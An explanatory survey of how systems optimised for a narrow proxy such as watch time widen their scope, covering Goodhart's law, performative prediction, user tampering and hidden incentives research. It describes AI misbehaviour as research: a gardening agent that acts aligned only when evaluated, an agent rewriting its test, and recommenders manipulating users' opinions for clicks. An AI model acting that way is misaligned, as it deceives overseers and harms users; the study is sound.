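# How a system optimised for one narrow measure can widen its own scope, and why its overseers may not notice

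## What does it mean for a system to widen its scope?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue far too large to browse. On a video platform, for example, a machine-learning model might predict how many minutes each visitor would spend watching each video, and the home page would list the videos in order of that prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a mathematical argument, but it is close to commercial practice. *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), co-written by employees of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, calls watch time a "pivotal proxy" for user satisfaction and predicts it to allocate traffic, keep users and raise revenue.

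The designers mean the model to match videos to tastes that viewers already have. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that success depends on predicting accurately what a person wants to watch. But watch time also rises if viewers come to prefer more absorbing videos or if creators start making whatever holds attention longest, and the average per user rises if people who watch little leave the platform. The rankings can influence all of these, so watch time can climb while the matching gets no better. A system's scope is the part of the world that it acts on to raise its number, whether or not anyone intended it to. On this platform, the scope may come to include what viewers like, what creators make and who stays.

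Even in Goodrow's account, it is hard to tell whether the system is finding a viewer's tastes or forming them. A tennis fan may get jazz videos because other tennis fans watch jazz. Goodrow's daughter became a fan of a video maker the system had recommended to her, which few people would call a malfunction.

### The basic terms

An output measure is the single number that people train, select or pay a system to raise. On the example platform, it is watch time. The measure is a proxy when it stands in for something the system's owners care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether viewers thought their evening was well spent. Watch time is an imperfect proxy even before anyone tries to raise it. Ma and colleagues point out that two users with the same interest in a video can have very different watch times, because one either skips at once or watches to the end, while the other's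 viewing times cluster around a single value.

YouTube has changed proxies more than once. Its recommender used to recommend videos by the number of clicks they received. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly landed on the channel. The company then added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to Goodrow. He also admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To account for such viewing, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate at four or five stars. Since viewers rate only some of what they watch, another model predicts the missing ratings. Such numbers affect more than the ranking, as Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's corporate metrics also guide how it pays its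 staff.

Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered while its earlier version was in use. Hardt's equation for the video example shows what this can do. With a model h in use, the average watch time Y of a video X is

E[Y | X] = α·q(X) + β·h(X)

where q(X) is something that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and h(X) is the predicted watch time. The coefficient α is the weight of quality, and β measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, through the prominence that a high prediction brings. Suppose that α is 1, that quality alone is worth 4 minutes, and that β is 0.5. If the model predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 6. The retrained model predicts 6, and people watch for 7; the next one predicts 7, and they watch for 7.5. The figures settle at 8, where prediction and outcome agree. Hardt calls a model at such a point performatively stable: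 it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The video has been the same throughout.

To decide between versions of a system, engineers usually run an A/B test. They split users at random, give each group a different version, and compare the output measure after some days or weeks. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Textbooks often describe the result as an agent whose goal is to maximise its total reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, object that trained models almost never meet their objective exactly, because model size, data and computing time are limited. So "the system maximises watch time" is shorthand for "training pushed the system towards more watch time".

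A time horizon is how far ahead an action's consequences still count towards the measure. A model that predicts minutes on the next video has a horizon of one video. YouTube explained its switch to watch time in the 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, saying that it favoured suggestions that increase the viewer's total time on the site, across both the next view and later ones.

### Goodhart's law

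Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further no longer helps the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values.

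*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. It describes a hypothetical regulator who has a true goal G but can act only on a metric M, and so accepts every state in which M reaches some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the hardest to escape, because it affects any inexact metric. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the goal and the noise follow independent bell curves of equal spread, a candidate who scores ten points above average on the metric will typically be only five points above average on the goal.

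In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that under-read the wind above their design limit, where the recorded speed no longer predicts damage as it did at lower speeds. Goodrow's late nights are plausibly another case, since the fifth hour of viewing may indicate much less about satisfaction than the first half-hour.

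Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure changes the relationship that made it useful. For example, a planner who uses a wind model to site windmills may build so many in one area that they change the wind there and invalidate the model. This can happen even if the planner is not ignorant or mistaken about anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an example from machine learning. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model trained to score answers may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

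Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The standard story, which may be legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the same label to a trained system that manipulates its own proxy. Its 2022 experiments left out this case because the models were too weak to attempt it.

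The regressional and extremal mechanisms can operate while nothing outside the selection changes. The causal and adversarial mechanisms require something outside it to change, so they matter most for scope. A Goodhart failure can still occur without a widened scope. For example, a club that drafts by height ends up with worse players than it hoped for, but it has acted on nothing beyond the draft. Scope can also widen without a Goodhart failure, as when a recommender gets someone interested in jazz and so changes their tastes, perhaps to everyone's benefit.

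### Three senses of wider scope, and what drives it

A system can widen its scope by affecting its measure through more causal routes, by changing more people and activities, or by using more actions or resources than its owners granted. On the video platform, the first happens when watch time, which used to grow because the system matched viewers with videos better, also grows because the system has changed viewers' tastes or the supply of videos. The second happens when creators re-edit their work, or when viewing takes hours from sleep or television. The owners planned some of this expansion. In a 2012 post, YouTube said that the average household also watched several hours of television a day, and that the company therefore had a lot of growing to do.

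Neither change requires any new power. The model still only puts a list in order, and an auditor who checked its permissions would find them unchanged. Exceeding permissions is more of a worry with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. An agent assigned to repair a piece of software might rewrite the test that scores the repair. That could happen in a sealed test environment and affect no one outside it.

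The widening can also come about in several ways. In one, some behaviour of the learner happens to shift viewers' tastes, watch time goes up, and training strengthens the behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning, which fits the world as it is. A learner will not necessarily adopt such a behaviour whenever one is available. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a study of learners whose outputs change their later input data, distinguishes three cases. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would tend to pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A recommender might gain by driving certain users away but never do so, because predicting which recommendations will make people leave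 is too hard.

Selection can produce the same result even when no learner has discovered anything. Suppose engineers build ten versions of the ranking, run A/B tests and keep the one with the most watch time. If that version won because it makes viewing slightly more habitual, the habit-forming trait survives into the next round, although no engineer chose it or explicitly coded for it.

Sometimes the people around a system adapt while the system itself stays the same. Soon after YouTube switched to watch time, it heard from creators who had shortened their videos, hoping viewers would watch a larger share of each, and from others who had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither tactic would reliably help, because it was rewarding a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. By the company's account, then, these creators had misunderstood the ranking,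 but their belief about what it measured was enough to make them change their work.

The remaining driver is the system's owners, who may deliberately extend its use, as YouTube did when it also set its recommender to limit the spread of misinformation. On a live platform, all four drivers can operate in the same month, and nobody can tell from a rise in total watch time alone which of them produced it.

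### Objective drift, goal drift, deception and bugs

Objective drift is a growing gap between a system's effects and what its owners intended, while the written measure stays the same. For example, a video platform might still rank by predicted watch time in its fifth year, as it did in its first. By then the audience, the creators and the data have changed, partly because of the ranking, so the same rule has different effects.

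Widening scope differs from a change in an agent's goal and from deceit. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, illustrates those two failures with two imaginary gardening systems whose owners want naturalistic beds of native plants. Alpha acquired a different idea of beauty in training, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and openly explains why. Beta accurately models what its owner likes, but its own goal is to save effort, and a plain lawn takes the least. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

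Young puts the contrast in terms of mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let H be the goal the human intends, A the agent's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O a marker equal to 1 when someone is evaluating the agent and 0 otherwise. Alpha's case is goal drift: I(H;A) is far below its maximum, while behaviour reflects the agent's goal equally well under either value of O. Beta's case is deceptive alignment:

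I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0)

Beta's behaviour reveals much less about its goal during an evaluation than at other times. An owner who visits only occasionally may be unable to tell which failure has occurred, because the owner sees only behaviour under observation. Young suggests evaluations at unpredictable times, which should expose Beta and make no difference to Alpha. The scheme is hard to apply because nobody can read an agent's goal directly in a complex model, and Young acknowledges that it does not account for change over time.

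Both definitions assume an agent with a goal, and a ranking model may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. One could stipulate that A is "maximise watch time", much as Young does for language models that exploit a flawed reward model. But A would then be the same in year five as in year one, so I(H;A) would not change and the formula would show no drift, however far the platform's effects had moved from what the designers intended. The ranking also involves no concealment, since it works the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

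A plain bug is code that departs from its specification. If the platform's timer counts minutes when a video is paused, the reported watch time is wrong, and correcting the timer corrects the report. Objective drift can occur even when the timer, model and ranking all work as specified, though a bug can also lead to it. Suppose the model is retrained on the faulty timings and begins to favour videos that people tend to pause and forget, and some creators notice and make more of them. Repairing the timer would fix the log the same day, but those creators would keep making videos for the old ranking until they found out that it had changed.

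## Why would optimising one number reach beyond the task?

The expectation that a system will widen its scope rests on four premises:

1. The output measure depends on things outside the task.
2. The system's outputs affect those things.
3. The search process, meaning whatever training or selection settles the system's behaviour, gives a behaviour credit for the gain it produces by that route.
4. Nothing in the measure makes the route cost more than it brings in.

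When all four conditions hold, the search will tend to favour behaviour that raises the number by changing things outside the task. On the video platform, watch time depends on viewers' tastes as well as on good matching, and recommendations can shift those tastes. If training counts next month's minutes, a recommendation that turns someone into a heavier viewer gets credit for the extra minutes, and the watch-time measure doesn't penalise the change in taste. However, the search may never find such behaviour, or may find easier gains within the task.

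Each premise can fail. If the measure is calculated from a fixed archive, it doesn't depend on the outside world. For example, if a model is scored on how well it labels ten thousand stored photographs, its score won't change when people start photographing different things. The same is true of a recommender scored on a fixed set of old viewing records, but not of one scored on how its current users respond.

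A weather forecast has no influence on the rain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model's influence with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They call the map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance r changes this distribution by at most εr, so when ε = 0 the model has no effect on the data. Influence can also work against the measure being optimised. For example, a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, which makes the prediction wrong.

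Many ordinary systems are trained on scores that don't count later effects. If a model's training score covers only the next click, the score is the same whether or not the user comes back tomorrow. Designers can also add a penalty for shifting users' preferences, but if the penalty is smaller than the gain, the shift still raises the overall score. The shift may also lower the measure itself, as when a push towards more extreme videos drives viewers away.

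### Learning and steering

For predictive models, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner turn the difference between fitting the world and moving it into an equation. A model's risk is its average error on some population. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement, so that D(φ) is today's audience and D(θ) is the audience that the replacement will produce. The replacement's error after deployment is

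Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right, the learning term, is the new model's error on people as they are now. The bracket, the steering term, is the change in error due to the change in people.

Suppose the old model errs by 0.32 on today's audience. The new one errs by 0.30 on the same audience, but by only 0.20 on the audience it creates. The equation becomes 0.20 = 0.30 + (−0.10). Of the total improvement of 0.12, learning contributed 0.02 and steering contributed 0.10. An engineer who compares 0.32 with 0.20 sees a much better model, though most of the improvement came from the audience becoming easier to predict.

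Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the equation a tautology, since it only adds and subtracts the same term. It is useful because it lets us state precisely which reductions in error a training process rewards. Ordinary retraining chooses θ to reduce error on existing data, so it works only on the learning term. The steering term may still change, for better or worse, but that round of training doesn't select for the change. A process that chooses models by their error after deployment rewards reductions in either term, and it will tend to choose models that steer when steering is the easier way to reduce error.

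### Causal influence diagrams

The equation does not show which part of the audience changed, or by what path. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) maps the possible paths with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of arrows with no loops. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its utility (here, the output measure) and circles for everything else. An arrow into the decision shows what the system can observe when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node can directly affect the second.

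In the recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through a node called "influenced user opinions". Another node, "original user opinions", represents what the user thought before seeing the posts.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by a counterfactual test. The test gives a variable X the value it would have had under some other decision, and otherwise keeps the original decision in place. If this changes expected utility under every policy that maximises it, the system has an incentive to control X. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

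The original opinions affect the measure, since a recommender would score better if all its users had started out with predictable tastes, but they fail this test because no arrow leads to them from the decision. The influenced opinions pass. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir strong emotions would bring in more clicks.

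The criterion is much better at ruling out an incentive than at establishing one, because no choice of numbers can create the incentive without a path, while a path shows only that some choice would. The actual effect may be tiny or may run the wrong way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of incentives, that someone must already know the causal relationships, and that relationships which change over time are hard to draw. The last limit is a problem for a platform whose creators and viewers keep adapting. The test also leaves out pure side effects. A recommender might coarsen public debate every time it runs, yet have no incentive to do so if the coarsening never feeds back into clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of what an agent intends that shares these graphical criteria but differs from the definition of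 a control incentive, so a path in a diagram is not evidence of intent either.

A designer can use the criterion to remove a path. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts instead of the clicks users make. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but still gets rewarded for showing posts that suit the user. The click model has to predict what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had not influenced them, and Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that people also change for their own reasons. A user who takes up politics unprompted would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

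### When the proxy leaves something out

The existence of a path does not determine how far a search will go along it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the extreme case, in which a system pushes its proxy as high as it can go. In the paper's model, L attributes describe the world, and a human wants more of every one. The proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

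They prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the proxy is the sum of those two, that none of the four can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. Shifting resources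 evenly from the second pair to the first raises total utility to 20, when all four are at 5. If the system keeps raising the proxy, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If and only if this condition holds, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

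This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Every attribute has to compete for the same resources, so the model excludes a platform on which more diverse content brings in enough revenue to cover its cost. The system must also be able to change every attribute and keep optimising until the proxy is as high as possible, which real training seldom achieves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the omitted attributes are held fixed and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They concede that it is difficult to hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has listed.

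The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining harm. He describes a world with two good features, happiness x and beauty y, where neither can fall below zero and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2, because beauty could then fall by only 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first ends in harm. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, though a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

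Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but may still leave people better off than before. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. Of the worlds that start at 3 and 3 and at 2 and 2, only the first satisfies Actual Balance.

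On a video platform, Actual Balance would hold if the community has some well-being now and no amount of revenue or engagement could make up for losing all of it. That seems plausible, but it is a value judgement that no platform metric could settle. Neth's results also describe only where the optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy could serve the platform's owners well for years before the losses outweighed the gains.

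### How a long horizon makes the route worth learning

None of this requires the system to look ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans examined a recommender that does look ahead, because it is trained by reinforcement learning to collect as many clicks as possible over a series of recommendations. They call it user tampering when such a system manipulates a user's opinions because doing so increases later engagement. This changes the user but leaves the click counter and the reward formula as they were.

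The system cannot observe opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both students, but Alice and Bob will respond differently to an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests, with a path from each recommendation through this variable to later clicks.

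Under one definition, tampering is learnable if a recommender system could raise its expected reward by affecting users' preferences. The system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

To see whether a learner would exploit it, they built a simulation with 30 recommendations per user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They included one effect, loosely based on social media research: showing users articles from the opposing side makes them, on average, more likely to click on articles from their own. A user on the strong left starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking a right-wing one, so recommending a right-wing article instead of a left-wing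 one immediately lowers expected clicks by 0.3.

Suppose this one recommendation raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44. After eight such articles, the expected extra clicks outweigh the 0.3 given up at the start. A learner that counts only the next click would never make this recommendation. To include later clicks, reinforcement learning uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a click k steps ahead counts for γ^k of a click now. Even with an endless run of later articles, the extra clicks are worth at most 0.04 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.3 only if γ is above about 0.88. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ at 0.999, so nearly every later click counted in full.

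The recommender learned through Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. With left-wing users, the learned policy showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the sequence, to identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left and right swapped. For the centrist user, on whom the built-in effect did not work, the policy followed the user's initial preferences, as the premises predict when the system has no influence.

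Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this more concerning, because training produced the manipulative policy even though a mostly harmless one would have done nearly as well. The similar rewards also suggest that tampering brought little extra reward. They used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, so it will exploit even a slight advantage. A noisier system on a live platform might never detect an advantage that small.

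The simulation is evidence that a far-sighted learner can find the route once it exists, but not that the route exists on any actual platform, because the polarising effect was assumed. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their setting as highly abstracted and say it is less informative about how tampering would appear in practice. In a follow-up, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' beliefs. He also says his work does not prove that such manipulation is happening.

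### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system to score highly does not generally make it a "reward optimizer". He uses the term for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would take the reward and skip the pizza. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so the trained network may pursue pizza, or have no strong goal, without pursuing reward. He later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world.

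The argument from the four premises holds despite the objection, because it depends only on selection. Training or A/B tests can favour a habit-forming quirk in a ranking model even if nothing inside the model represents watch time. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target*, a reply to Turner, doubts that the selection people apply is strong enough to produce policies that have reward as a goal. The commenter may well be right, but the ranking model would still have the quirk.

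This reply is limited because selection can strengthen only behaviour that the system has produced, or something close to it, and only if the gain stands out from the noise. Suppose a recommender has learned to show opposing articles because they once made users click more. If the effect wears off, a system that pursued clicks would drop the tactic as soon as it noticed, while a system with a trained habit would carry on until the next round of training. If engineers block the articles, only the system that pursued clicks might look for another way to get them. So the reply supports the prediction that scope will widen along routes that training has rewarded, but not the stronger claim that the system will hunt for new routes or resist correction.

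Turner's objection weakens the diagrams more than the tampering simulation. Everitt and colleagues define an incentive by what every optimal policy would do, and a trained network is not an optimal policy. Their criterion can identify a route that optimisation might reward, but whether a given system takes it has to be tested by experiment. The simulation lies outside the setting Turner had in mind, since Q-learning estimates future reward explicitly and picks actions by that estimate.

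How long the trained behaviour lasts depends partly on when training stops. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that a system steers towards from the success metric that shaped it. The metric stops shaping a system whose training ends at release, but continues to shape one that keeps learning while in use. A recommender that its owners retrain every day is closer to the second kind, so each day's model is fitted partly to the previous day's changes in the audience.

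## Can a short-sighted learner do it without planning?

The tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated relied on a learner that gave later clicks nearly full weight, so setting the discount factor to zero looks like a safeguard. Researchers have proposed short-sighted learners for this purpose. *MONA* (2025), for example, describes agents that optimise only the reward for their next action, so that training does not teach them multi-step ways to exploit a faulty reward.

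David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found that this safeguard can fail without any change to the learner's objective. They presented the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Their full paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, contains two small tests and a simulated news site. They call the tests the first published method for checking which incentives a learning algorithm picks up.

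An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed, so that the learner would tend not to pick up the behaviour it rewards, even with ample capacity and experience. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it fitted itself to the test answers, but engineers keep the test data out of training, which hides the incentive without removing it.

A learner that ignores an incentive may simply be too small, too briefly trained or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

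### A worse guess that pays off later

In the prediction test, the learner receives no inputs and guesses two numbers every round. The first number is exactly 0 in a calm round and comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ² in a noisy round. The second always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the squared error, so the best guess for both numbers is always 0. But if the learner's second guess is above 0.5, the next round will be calm, and otherwise it will be noisy.

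Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always guesses 0 and 0 has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while one that always guesses 0 and just over 0.5 has an expected squared error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the error in each round and removes 1 from the error in the next.

Ordinary training adjusts the guesses to reduce the error in the current round. This moves the second guess back towards 0, because the trick's reduction in error comes a round later and training doesn't count it when adjusting that guess. Learners trained this way almost never used the trick.

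Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower process that compares models or settings and keeps the best, to the inner loop that trains each model. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and scores them all after every T steps, a period called the interval. It then gives the worst fifth of the learners copies of the best fifth's parameters and settings, and changes every learner's settings slightly at random. In this test the only such setting was the learning rate, and the score was the squared error on the last step of the interval, the same quantity that the inner loop was already reducing.

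With this outer loop and a large population, many learners failed the test. The random targets keep shifting the guesses, so in a large population some will be above 0.5 by chance. These learners get calm rounds and low errors, so the outer loop copies them over learners whose guesses are actually better.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, the other player is the learner's own previous move. The rewards are:

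| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the next round counts for more than half as much as this one. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the next round counts for nothing and the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner that cooperates more often than it defects fails the test, because it is giving up reward now for a better state later.

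The inner loop used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, to adjust a single number that set the learner's chance of defecting. The learner passed the test when trained this way alone. When population-based training was added as the outer loop, learners in large populations often came to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short. Population size matters because the outer loop can only spread behaviour that some learner already shows. Given the random starting values in the experiment, about 14 learners in 1,000 would begin with more than a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, so a population of 10 would usually contain none.

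### How selection gets around short-sightedness

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the inner loop. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperating in every one of those rounds loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, because the benefit of the last move arrives too late to count. If T is 1, cooperating only loses reward, but if T is 10, it loses 5 and gains 9. As this suggests, learners became cooperative only when T was greater than 1.

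Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think this training method also picks up a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated last time too, and so probably starts the round in the better state. If it cooperates with a steady probability p, its average reward in any single round is p/2 − 1/2, which rises with p even though cooperating lowers the reward in that round. The outer loop compares whole learners, so a cooperative learner gets credit for the state that its earlier moves produced.

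In an example in the paper's appendix, five learners all cooperate until one starts to defect. Its reward rises from 0 to 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. In the next round, the copy also earns 1/2 because it has inherited a good state, but the original defector's reward drops to −1/2 because of its own earlier defection. If we extend the example by one round, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over the defectors.

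The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so that its estimate for each move was the average reward the move had brought. The learner usually chose the move with the higher average and explored at a rate of 10 per cent. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But it tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −1/2. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, with the two estimates almost equal.

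In a larger set of 30 runs, the learner learned to defect in all but 10. Even those 10 needed a hand-picked start, in which the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its initial state to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Some learners were still cooperating at the end of longer runs, of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, but nobody has proved that they would continue indefinitely.

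Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend directly on their own policy in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They prove that if a learner of this general type settles on a policy, every move the policy makes must be the best available given that policy. Steady cooperation can't meet this condition, because defecting would always add 1/2. This fits the near-equal estimates in the Q-learning runs, which suggest that the learner keeps switching because an occasional defection earns a high reward and raises the estimate for defecting, and repeated defection then lowers it. The fit is only approximate, since the theorem assumes that exploration fades away and the experiment kept it constant.

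Bell and colleagues mention recommender systems as a practical example. A user may decide not to watch a cat video because they expect the system to then fill their page with cats. The success of one recommendation therefore depends on the system's general policy as well as on the video.

Economists have described a similar effect between competing programs. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed short-sighted learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. When both defect, their estimates of the value of defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates of its value hardly change and still reflect the time when both were cooperating. Both learners then drift back to cooperation. The effect disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all moves at the same speed. This supports the correlation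 explanation, but it is not a replication, because each learner faces another learner rather than its own past. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) is less closely related, because the cooperation it proves requires learners that give the future enough weight.

No replication or extension of the Krueger experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence that population-based training reveals hidden incentives still rests on the original runs.

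### A simulated news site

The simulated site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. The user's interest in the top article's type then grows. Users of the same type as the visitor also become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the top article interested the visitor. Krueger and colleagues based the growth in interest on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a story more believable if they have seen it before.

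The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 learners with and without population-based training, in 20 trials with matching random seeds. Every ten steps, the outer loop of population-based training replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. The recommenders became accurate sooner with this training, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

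The researchers built drift into the simulation, so its existence proves nothing here. They wanted to know whether the outer loop would increase it. One objection is that population-based training just made the recommenders learn faster, so they reached the same point earlier. To check, the researchers compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only above 60 per cent accuracy. This only partly answers the objection. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so drift itself raises accuracy, and comparing at equal accuracy can't fully separate cause from effect.

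The pattern also depended on a fairly even mix of users at the start and on the user base changing faster than individual users' interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude picture of reality.

### Context swapping

They also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which uses one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop scores that learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that takes its place, which is a competitor because the outer loop ranks learners against each other.

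In both tests this reduced failures almost to the level of the plain learners, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well with only ten learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent.

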